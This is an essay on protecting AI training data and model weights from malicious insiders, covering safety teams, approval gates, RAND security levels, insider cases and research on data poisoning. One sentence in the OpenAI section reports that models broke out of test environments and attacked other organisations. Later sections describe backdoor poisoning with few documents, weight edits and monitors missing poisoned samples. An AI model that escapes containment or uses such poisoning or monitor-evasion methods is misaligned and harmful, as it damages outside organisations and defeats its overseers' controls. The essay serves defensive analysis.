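OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, led by MIT professor Aleksander Madry, to measure whether new models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological or cyber attacks. The company moved Madry to other work in July 2024, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions.

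Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham has led, studies what the company's newest models could do in areas such as hacking and biology. In March 2026 Anthropic made it part of the Anthropic Institute, a research group under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders.

All three teams mostly study what a model can do, or what an outsider can make it do. The security department is largely responsible for finding out who inside the company could have altered the model, and companies publish much less about that department's work. An organisation that copied one of these teams would gain useful tests, but it would still have nobody monitoring who edits the training data.

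### How teams lose their influence

Many of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed joined projects late. In eleven accounts, testing began only after developers had built the software, and in four it began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework, so managers have a reason not to want one. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the defenders (the blue team) should win. Another tester's group found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system. The defenders could not fix this because the weakness lay in the system's basic design, and management ordered the group to stop.

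Ren and colleagues call this resistance, and use "inertia" for the narrowing of ideas that comes from working too closely with developers or relying on experts instead of users. They also found companies doing the minimum regulators required. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would go after another company. The testers often had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

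Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, even in China. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. The participants tested for harmful output, not sabotage. A team that looks for tampering by colleagues will probably meet more resistance than they did, because each of its findings may implicate one of those colleagues.

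A company can also dissolve the team. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that a handful of other safety staff left too. In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved another team, AGI Readiness, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use, left at the same time.

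Neither team worked mainly on malicious design. OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other groups, which need not weaken safety work, since teams that build models should include safety specialists. But responsibility that one team held is now divided among several managers who have products to ship, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone still does the work.

### The warnings at OpenAI

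Some OpenAI staff raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, five people told Reuters in a report published by NDTV. In 2023 an outsider broke into the company's internal messaging. OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI (Fortune, 2024). That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, shared a memo with some board members arguing that China could infiltrate the company. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo. The Information reported that the company accused him of leaking to journalists.

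The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations.

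OpenAI disputes the overall account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that it takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers found. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster". Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

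The reporters saw the emails, which makes this stronger evidence than the memories of former staff, but it doesn't mean better monitoring would have stopped the attacks. Reporters also have more reason to look for warnings after something has gone wrong, so the record contains few warnings that executives ignored without harm following. If the account is accurate, the emails show that employees had no way to delay a test once the executives had refused.

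After the summer's incidents, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, took charge of securing the company's internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. That is far more people than most safety teams get, but they work under a product executive who can return them to product work when a deadline approaches. OpenAI has since said that it is planning its "next internal security sprint". A sprint is a poor substitute for a standing team because an insider can wait until it ends.

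### Power to stop a run, and to get things fixed

The simplest remedy is to let the team pause a training run on its own authority for a short period, such as three days. An executive would then have to decide in writing whether to resume, and send a copy of the decision to the audit committee. The executive could still overrule the team, but not by failing to respond.

Large training runs normally save copies of the model as they go, so a pause wastes machine time without destroying the work. If each processor costs $2 an hour, 10,000 idle processors cost $480,000 a day, or $1.44 million for three days. A company can afford that occasionally, but not every week on a vague suspicion. Delaying a release could cost much more, and most of the resistance will be to such delays.

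A corrupt member of the safety team could use the power to stop training for sabotage, doing with official permission what the ByteDance intern admitted to. Two members should therefore have to agree to a pause, and the system should record their reasons. If they suspect a particular engineer, a sudden pause will alert that person, so it may be better to preserve copies of everything and watch for a while.

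Later in 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns, The New York Times reported. Researchers' objections could therefore stop a release there, at least after several public incidents. A rule agreed in advance would make such decisions depend less on whether incidents had made the news.

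Even a finding that everyone accepts can get lost, so each one needs an owner in the group that must fix it, a deadline, and a retest by the person who found it. If management decides not to fix a weakness, a named executive should sign the decision and set a date to reconsider it. The board should see how many findings are overdue and which have missed more than one deadline.

Reports from outside need the same treatment. In September 2026 researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told OpenAI about a bug that could expose a user's private chat logs on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation told The New York Times that the report languished in the official reporting programme until he contacted friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the bug and paid the group $500. A researcher without such contacts might have waited much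 longer.

### What an outsider can look for

A customer, regulator or job applicant usually can't inspect the logs and must rely on what the company discloses. An impressive team name and a published framework are weak signs because they are easy to produce. A stronger sign is if the company can describe a time when the team delayed something valuable, what the team had found and how long the delay lasted. A team that has never delayed anything may have been lucky, but it may also lack the power to do so or be brought in too late to use it.

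Outsiders can often find out from public profiles whether the team consists of experienced people or recent graduates, and how long its leaders tend to stay. When a company dissolves or merges a safety team, outsiders can ask who took over each of its duties, and "everyone is responsible for safety" is not an adequate answer. Security researchers can also report a real flaw through the official channel and time the response, although this tests how the company handles ordinary bugs and only hints at how it treats bad news from its own staff.

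A large customer can ask more direct questions before signing a contract. It can ask who could pause a training run tonight, when someone last did so, at what stage of the last model's development the team started work, and how many of the team's findings are past their deadlines. The company should be able to answer these questions without revealing the details of a weakness, which it may have good reasons to withhold. The customer should also ask whether the team can examine a change that the chief executive ordered, and who would be told if the change looked wrong, because a team that can tell only the chief executive offers little protection against that executive.

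## Securing the process by which a model is built

A safety team cannot watch every change to a model, so most of the protection has to come from rules that the company's systems enforce. Most of these rules predate AI. Banks, armies and software companies devised them to stop one person from stealing, altering or destroying something valuable, and they need little adjustment to protect datasets and weights.

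Security specialists divide the job into protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. Fine-tuning data lose their confidentiality if a rival obtains a copy, their integrity if someone changes the answers in them without permission, and their availability if someone deletes them before a training run. All three kinds of breach have happened at AI companies. A Google engineer copied confidential files, someone at xAI altered Grok's system prompt, and an engineer in Beijing deleted another department's data.

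A measure that protects against one kind of attack may do nothing against others. Encryption stops a thief from reading stolen weights, but an engineer who holds the key can still alter them. Backups protect well against deletion but poorly against tampering, because a company that backs up its training data every night will also back up any poisoned examples in it.

### One change, gate by gate

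Suppose an engineer at a large developer wants to add 3,000 coding examples bought from an outside supplier to the next model's fine-tuning data.

She first needs permission to work on the dataset. Under least-privilege access, people get only the access their current work requires, and lose it when the work ends. She can propose changes to the coding data but can't open the medical data, the filters or the weights. This stops a curious colleague on another team, or someone with a login stolen from the marketing department, from reaching the dataset. It doesn't stop the engineer herself or anyone using her login. The company also has to limit her AI agents in the same way and revoke old access, such as the login the engineer in Beijing used.

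The training examples come from outside, so they should be held where they can do no harm before they reach the training systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, proposes keeping all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. Screening should catch known malicious code and crude poisoning, but according to the draft, the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An insider could also weaken the screening software, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally testing whether it still rejects samples known to be bad.

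Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can make a harmful change alone. Accountants use it when they forbid the person who orders goods to pay the invoice. In model development, the engineer who chooses the training examples doesn't approve them, start the training run or set the tests that the finished model must pass, so she can't remove a test that would expose her. Separation fails if two people cooperate, and a firm with only one machine-learning engineer can't really use it.

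Two-person control then requires a colleague to approve the change. He should see exactly what would be added, where it came from and why she wants it. He may notice that a batch of "coding examples" contains several hundred about elections, but he is unlikely to read all 3,000. If 30 are poisoned and he reads 50 at random, he has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and he may not recognise it. An AI system could read every example, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write material to mislead AI reviewers.

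Once the reviewer approves the file, the software calculates its hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even a comma in the file. The engineer and the reviewer sign the hash with their private cryptographic keys, and the signed entry goes into the provenance record along with the supplier's name, the date and the filters applied. The training job checks the file against the hash and does not start if they don't match. This prevents an attacker from swapping in a poisoned file after a clean one has been approved. But if the file was already poisoned when the reviewer approved it, the signatures prove only who approved it. Someone who steals both keys can also forge the approval. Signing tools already exist. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released one for models.

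Signing is harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the weights, data and settings at each step, but expect storage to become a serious bottleneck. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving and signing it only every thousand steps would take 200 terabytes, which a large developer can afford, but someone could interfere between saves.

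Every gate also writes to a log. To make it hard to edit the log unnoticed, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The company keeps another copy on write-once storage, controlled by people who can't change the training data. The log doesn't block tampering with the model by itself, though it may deter someone who expects to be investigated. It also preserves entries that were false when they were recorded. For example, ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* describes an allegation that a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at his Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

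Before the model goes to customers, Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise the release, and someone independent to confirm that the weights on the servers match the approved copy. Repeating this check after release would detect if someone later swapped in a different model, but not a backdoor learned from the 3,000 examples, because the approved copy contains it too.

### How much a second reviewer helps

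In the earlier example, 20 people could alter training, and there was about a 1% chance each year that one of them would try something malicious. Suppose the company now requires a second person to approve each change. If approvers checked every change and recognised every malicious one, an attacker would need an accomplice. At the same invented rate of one malicious person in 2,000, and if people turn malicious independently, the risk would fall to 1% × 1/2,000, or 0.0005% a year.

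Real approvers are busy, and if one in ten approves without looking, the attacker gets through at least a tenth of the time. The risk is then about 1% × 1/10, or 0.1%. This tenfold reduction is well worth having, but the remaining risk is two hundred times the figure calculated for careful, independent approvers.

The risk is 0.1% only if the attacker can't choose who approves the change. Most people who have worked in a team for a few months know who approves everything without checking, and if the attacker can send the change to that person, the risk goes back to 1%. The system should therefore choose the approver at random. It should also flag repeated attempts, because an attacker who can withdraw rejected changes and make up to ten attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of drawing an inattentive approver at least once. Attentive approvers will also miss some malicious changes. If they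 miss half, the risk from a single attempt is 0.55%, so requiring a second person cuts the original 1% risk by slightly less than half.

A company can improve these odds by occasionally slipping an obviously faulty change into the queue and seeing who approves it. Rotating the approvers makes it harder for two people to collude. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend enforcing the rule in software, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. A written policy is much weaker because one person can skip it in a hurry.

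xAI found this out in May 2025. It said that whoever changed Grok's prompt had circumvented its existing review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The second promise is the most relevant to an insider, but outsiders can't verify it. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one actually running, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

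In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a software update that had restored outdated instructions, which it said were active for 16 hours. It did not describe the update as unauthorised. A review rule offers little protection against a bad change that reviewers accept, and the promised monitoring did not prevent hours of public damage.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 routes an attacker could use to steal a model. It also proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should probably be able to stop.

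| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets are only a guide. An insider may need no money, and one who works for a foreign intelligence service belongs in one of the last two rows. The RAND researchers advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and start insider-risk programmes. They thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and that achieving it would probably require government help.

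Others have since built on the scale. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 2 for models with certain dangerous capabilities and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues drafted their standard for level 5. It covers measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips, so that developers could reach the level by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The weights would be kept in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and two approved people would have to be present at all times in the areas that house the network. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

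Developers' own claims are more modest and hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminals, corporate spies and employees, but it covers states only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic put it into effect in May 2025, requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The same month, it excluded employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. These employees are among the people a defender against malicious design most needs to consider. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the standard. OpenAI describes its measures without claiming a RAND level. It now regularly reviews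 the security of its internal tools. Three people told Reuters that it had not done so before, according to NDTV.

Two small security firms say they got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. In October, Cathedral Systems said it had reached Anthropic's internal messaging, where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Reuters reported no access to weights in either case, and both companies may guard their weights much better than these systems. But an attacker who wants to alter a model can learn a great deal from the code and the conversations.

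### Why protection against theft is not enough

Banerjee and Aarne object that this effort has gone mostly into preventing theft. Customers notice outages at once, so market pressure ensures availability. RAND has published a threat model and a set of security levels for confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity, so nobody could say that a company had reached, for instance, level 3 against tampering.

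Access controls and two-person approval hinder both theft and tampering, but limits on outgoing data only stop theft. These limits work because model weights are so large. Over a connection capped at one megabit a second, copying out 2 terabytes would take about six months. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents amount to roughly a megabyte of text, which an attacker could send in over the same connection in about ten seconds.

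The draft standard for level 5 partly addresses the objection, since it lists integrity as a goal and treats training data as a possible route of attack. But the screening it requires depends on research that may not succeed, and the standard leaves measures specific to misaligned AI systems for a later version. The two researchers' objection still seems right about the published commitments, which mainly describe who could steal a model. A customer worried about tampering should ask a developer how many people can currently change the training data without a second person knowing.

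### What the record shows about insiders

An insider-risk programme monitors people rather than the changes that the gates check. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that it bring together security, legal, human resources and facilities staff, so that someone sees a late-night login, a recent grievance and an unusual badge entry together. If the signs are serious enough, the programme can suspend the person's access while it investigates.

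The best-documented insiders at American technology companies took information. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets for China. According to the indictment, he began uploading files to a personal account about two years before he was charged. Google did not learn until after he resigned that he had been presenting himself as chief executive of a Chinese company. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* mentions Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter worker found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics. No insider has been convicted of planting a backdoor in a leading AI model. Perhaps nobody has tried, but careful tampering, unlike copying files, may leave no evidence that an investigator would recognise.

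The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, is also about taking information and remains unproven. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about 30 September 2026 staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it.

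Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings from OpenAI, made throughout September, on Alfozan's computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes. His lawyers said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for the Saudi government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. By 3 December prosecutors wanted the bond revoked,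 Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports.

If the allegations are true, two-person control over the training data would have made no difference, because placing the recorder took only a few minutes in an empty room. A recorder can't alter a model, but it could reveal which projects matter and who runs them, and so help someone who wanted to alter one.

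Fields with longer experience of insider threats give little reason to rely on vetting. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two specialists in nuclear security, drew lessons from failures at nuclear sites, in armies and elsewhere. They advise organisations not to assume that background checks solve the problem, that colleagues will understand warning signs, that staff follow the security rules, or that insiders act alone. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, and two-person control cannot be relied on to stop two insiders who work together. The guide is good evidence of how protection fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong.

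One case is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council review found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

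Screening failed whether or not Ivins was guilty. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts that had read his psychiatric records reported that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known of it when it hired him. The records were available, but nobody followed them up. The panel did have the benefit of hindsight, since its members already knew that the FBI blamed Ivins when they read his records. Ivins had also helped the FBI analyse anthrax samples early in the investigation, much as ByteDance's former intern, according to his colleagues, sat in the meetings about the faults he was causing.

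A 2005 report by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University provides more systematic evidence, from 49 cases of insiders sabotaging computer systems. In about four-fifths of the cases, the insider had behaved in a worrying way beforehand. More than half of the insiders were former employees, which supports the inexpensive and inoffensive step of cancelling logins on the day someone leaves.

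Worrying behaviour is much harder to use. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a saboteur, and worrying behaviour appears in 80% of saboteurs and 5% of everyone else. If the company flagged everyone who showed it, about 100 innocent people would be flagged, and the chance that any given flagged person was the saboteur would be less than 1%. The 5% and the single saboteur are invented, but any rare crime produces a similar result. Worrying behaviour may justify a conversation with a manager or a closer look at recent changes, but it can't justify treating someone as a suspect.

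No published comparison shows whether AI companies with insider-risk programmes suffer fewer insider attacks than those without. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because a company with a good programme will catch more malicious insiders and so appear to have more of them.

### What it costs

Reviewing changes takes up engineers' time. If a developer makes 50 changes a day to its important datasets and each takes 20 minutes to review, that adds up to nearly 17 hours, or about a full day's work for two engineers. A large company can spare them. The delay is often a bigger problem, because an engineer who could once test an idea before lunch may have to wait until the next morning for approval.

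The highest security level would be far more burdensome. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding wherever software can reach the weights directly, so engineers would have to test and sign every program before running it there. They also accept that training one model across several distant sites might become impossible. Researchers could still run experimental code freely in confined areas away from the weights. Most companies could make a similar distinction at any security level, with strict checks on data and models that customers will eventually use and looser checks on experiments that nobody will keep. They would then have to ensure that no model moves between the two areas without passing the checks.

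Banerjee and Aarne want to divide the work on data filters among separate teams, so that few insiders understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this secrecy may produce worse filters, and that it concentrates power in the researchers who do see everything.

Security measures also burden staff. Under the draft standard, even the least sensitive jobs require a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. People in more sensitive posts would have to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those in the most sensitive posts would have to accept restrictions on later employment. Some good researchers will refuse, especially in a field that grew out of universities and where people are used to discussing their work openly. Managers may also treat the Ding and Alfozan cases as a reason to suspect foreigners, on whom AI companies depend heavily. If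 a company responded to the Ivins case by monitoring employees' mental health, it would mostly teach them to avoid treatment. Monitoring what people do to the data and weights is less intrusive than monitoring their lives, and more likely to catch tampering.

Will DePue complains that competition punishes the company that slows down, which is a fair description of the incentives. A developer pays for security immediately, while its customers can't easily tell whether a model has been protected from tampering, and a rival that skips the work may release first. The complaint applies more to air-gapped networks than to signed datasets and randomly chosen reviewers, which cost a few salaries at a company that spends billions on computing. A common requirement would help with the expensive measures, because no developer would fall behind a rival by complying.

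## Checking training data and model weights for tampering

Signatures and hashes can't show whether a dataset was clean when reviewers approved it. Someone has to inspect the data itself, and a poisoned document can look like an ordinary web page.

Training datasets are also far too large for a person to read. A model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, might train on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). If the average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents. A person reading one a minute in ordinary working hours would need more than 2,000 years.

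### How little poison is enough

Earlier poisoning research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an impractical amount of text, so training on more data seemed to offer some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found it wrong, at least for simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne cite this 250-document experiment.

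The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and trained every combination three times. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger and to write normally otherwise.

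The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

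The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers tried a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They found the same when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is about the simplest there is, and of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during initial training. They didn't test whether it would survive the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. A more complex behaviour, such as sabotaging only certain customers' software, might need many more examples,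 and no one has shown otherwise.

The experiment also does not cover models above 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne think it suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from a small amount of poisoned data. Assuming that any model could be poisoned this way is sensible for a threat model, but it goes well beyond the four sizes that Souly and colleagues trained.

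Defenders should at least stop relying on clean data to dilute poisoned documents or on spot checks to find them. If 250 documents in a set of 260 million are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one.

### Source records and filters

A record of where training data came from lets the company concentrate its checks on the riskiest sources. Text that anyone could have published last month deserves more suspicion than a licensed archive of old newspapers. The record also helps after an investigator finds a poisoned file. If it shows which account uploaded the file, she can pull everything else from that account and may find other poisoned files.

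This works only if the company still has the data. In a self-described rough research note, Forethought suggests saving all training data so that auditors can use it when they examine the finished model. It expects audits without such tracking to be ultimately inadequate. It also advises extra caution with data generated midway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model could tailor innocent-looking examples to it. The company would add such data only after tracing and vetting its origin.

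Attackers can tamper with training data even when it comes from a reputable source. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which most developers would consider one of their better sources.

Filters examine the content of the data. The simplest use fixed rules to remove, for example, duplicates, known malware and long runs of random characters. A rule against random characters would probably have caught the documents in the 250-document experiment, since each ended in several hundred random tokens. But *Defense via Consensus* (2026) points out that a filter needs a detectable signature. If an attacker supplied neat, plausible code to train the model to write subtly insecure code, the same rule wouldn't catch it.

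The same paper proposes managing without one by treating independently sourced datasets as backups for each other. If only one of several datasets pushes the model towards a new behaviour, the others can be used to block the change. This would thwart an attacker who had compromised a single supplier, but it offers much less protection against one who posts the same material across the web.

### Using a second model to read the data

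A company can also ask another AI model to read the examples and rate how suspicious they look. Lamerton and Roger tried this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* on the data they had used to train their secretly loyal models. They mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in several proportions and took 100 at random from each mix. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, then rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

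| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, fell as the poison became rarer, though the counts are so small that one conversation more or less would change the last row completely. Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring identifies poisoned samples reliably, but nine correct flags are weak evidence for that.

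Precision also doesn't count the poisoned conversations that the monitor missed. Random samples of 100 from these mixes should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. The poisoned conversations should have been fairly easy to spot, because some showed an assistant encouraging political violence.

Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when one conversation in 32 is poisoned, but with as little poison as Souly and colleagues used, a sample of 100 would almost never contain any, so the monitor would have to read the whole dataset. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading 260 billion tokens would cost $260,000, and reading a dataset a hundred times larger would cost $26 million. If the bill were $26 million, a developer might sensibly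 use cheap rules first and send the monitor only text that looks odd or comes from a doubtful source.

### Living with false alarms

Screening all the training data also produces many false alarms, because nearly all of it is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. At two minutes per document, one person working full time would need more than eight weeks to check them all.

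The table shows how other arrangements would change this, with the same invented error rates and the same 250 poisoned documents.

| Arrangement | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on a million documents | 225 | about 10,000 | 2% |
| A second, independent filter on whatever the first one flags | about 200 | about 100 | 67% |
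| A second filter that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | about 200 | about 5,000 | 4% |
| One filter on the 50,000 documents without a trusted source | 225 | about 500 | 31% |
| One filter on a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples | 225 | about 100 | 70% |

A second filter helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two similar language models will probably wrongly flag the same odd but harmless documents, which removes most of the benefit. Pairing a language model with a search of the source records would work better. Adding a second filter also lets more poisoned documents through, because it misses a tenth of those the first one caught.

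Good records reduce the number of documents to check. The 31% figure assumes that all the poison is in the 50,000 documents without a trusted source, so it depends on the company having trusted the right sources. Fine-tuning sets are small, so if an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, those examples make up a larger share of a fine-tuning set and are easier to find. However, the filter still wrongly flags about 100 examples when a small dataset is clean.

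With data from the web, a developer can delete everything the filter flags without checking it first, though this also removes about 1% of its clean text. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to install the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker could plant ten times as many, or learn how the filter works and write documents that pass it. It seems better to delete everything flagged and also have people examine the most suspicious few hundred documents, because otherwise nobody learns of the attack.

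### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a poisoned document need not contain anything a filter could notice by reading it. In the original experiment, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, it came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

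Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from a teacher model to a student model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes an experiment in which the teacher only paraphrased existing text, under strict checks that it kept the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A human reviewer who read all of the contradictory text would, if anything, have expected the preference to fall.

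Filters that judge content cannot be relied on to catch subliminal learning, and more elaborate methods have had mixed results. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it, does not work reliably here. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that gradients, the adjustments that training examples make to a model's weights, correlated with the trait they had given the teacher model. An auditor might therefore be able to detect the trait from how the data change a model, though this is an early result and not yet a working test.

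The risk from subliminal learning may be limited. The evidence is mostly about favourite animals and about students that start from the same model as the teacher. Results across different models are mixed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* mentions a finding that the trait can disappear when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's weights face less risk.

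The requirement for a shared starting point also suggests that the most exposed are developers that use one version of their model to write training examples for the next, and small firms that fine-tune a published model on examples from a supplier who used the same one. In both cases the models already match, whereas an outsider who posts numbers on a website can't easily match a company's private model. Both groups should record which model wrote each batch of examples and test that model for unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests this may work where filtering the text fails.

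### Comparing weights with a known original

An attacker with access to a model's stored weights can tamper with the model without poisoning its training data. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that a small edit to a model's weights can hide a backdoor from ordinary tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

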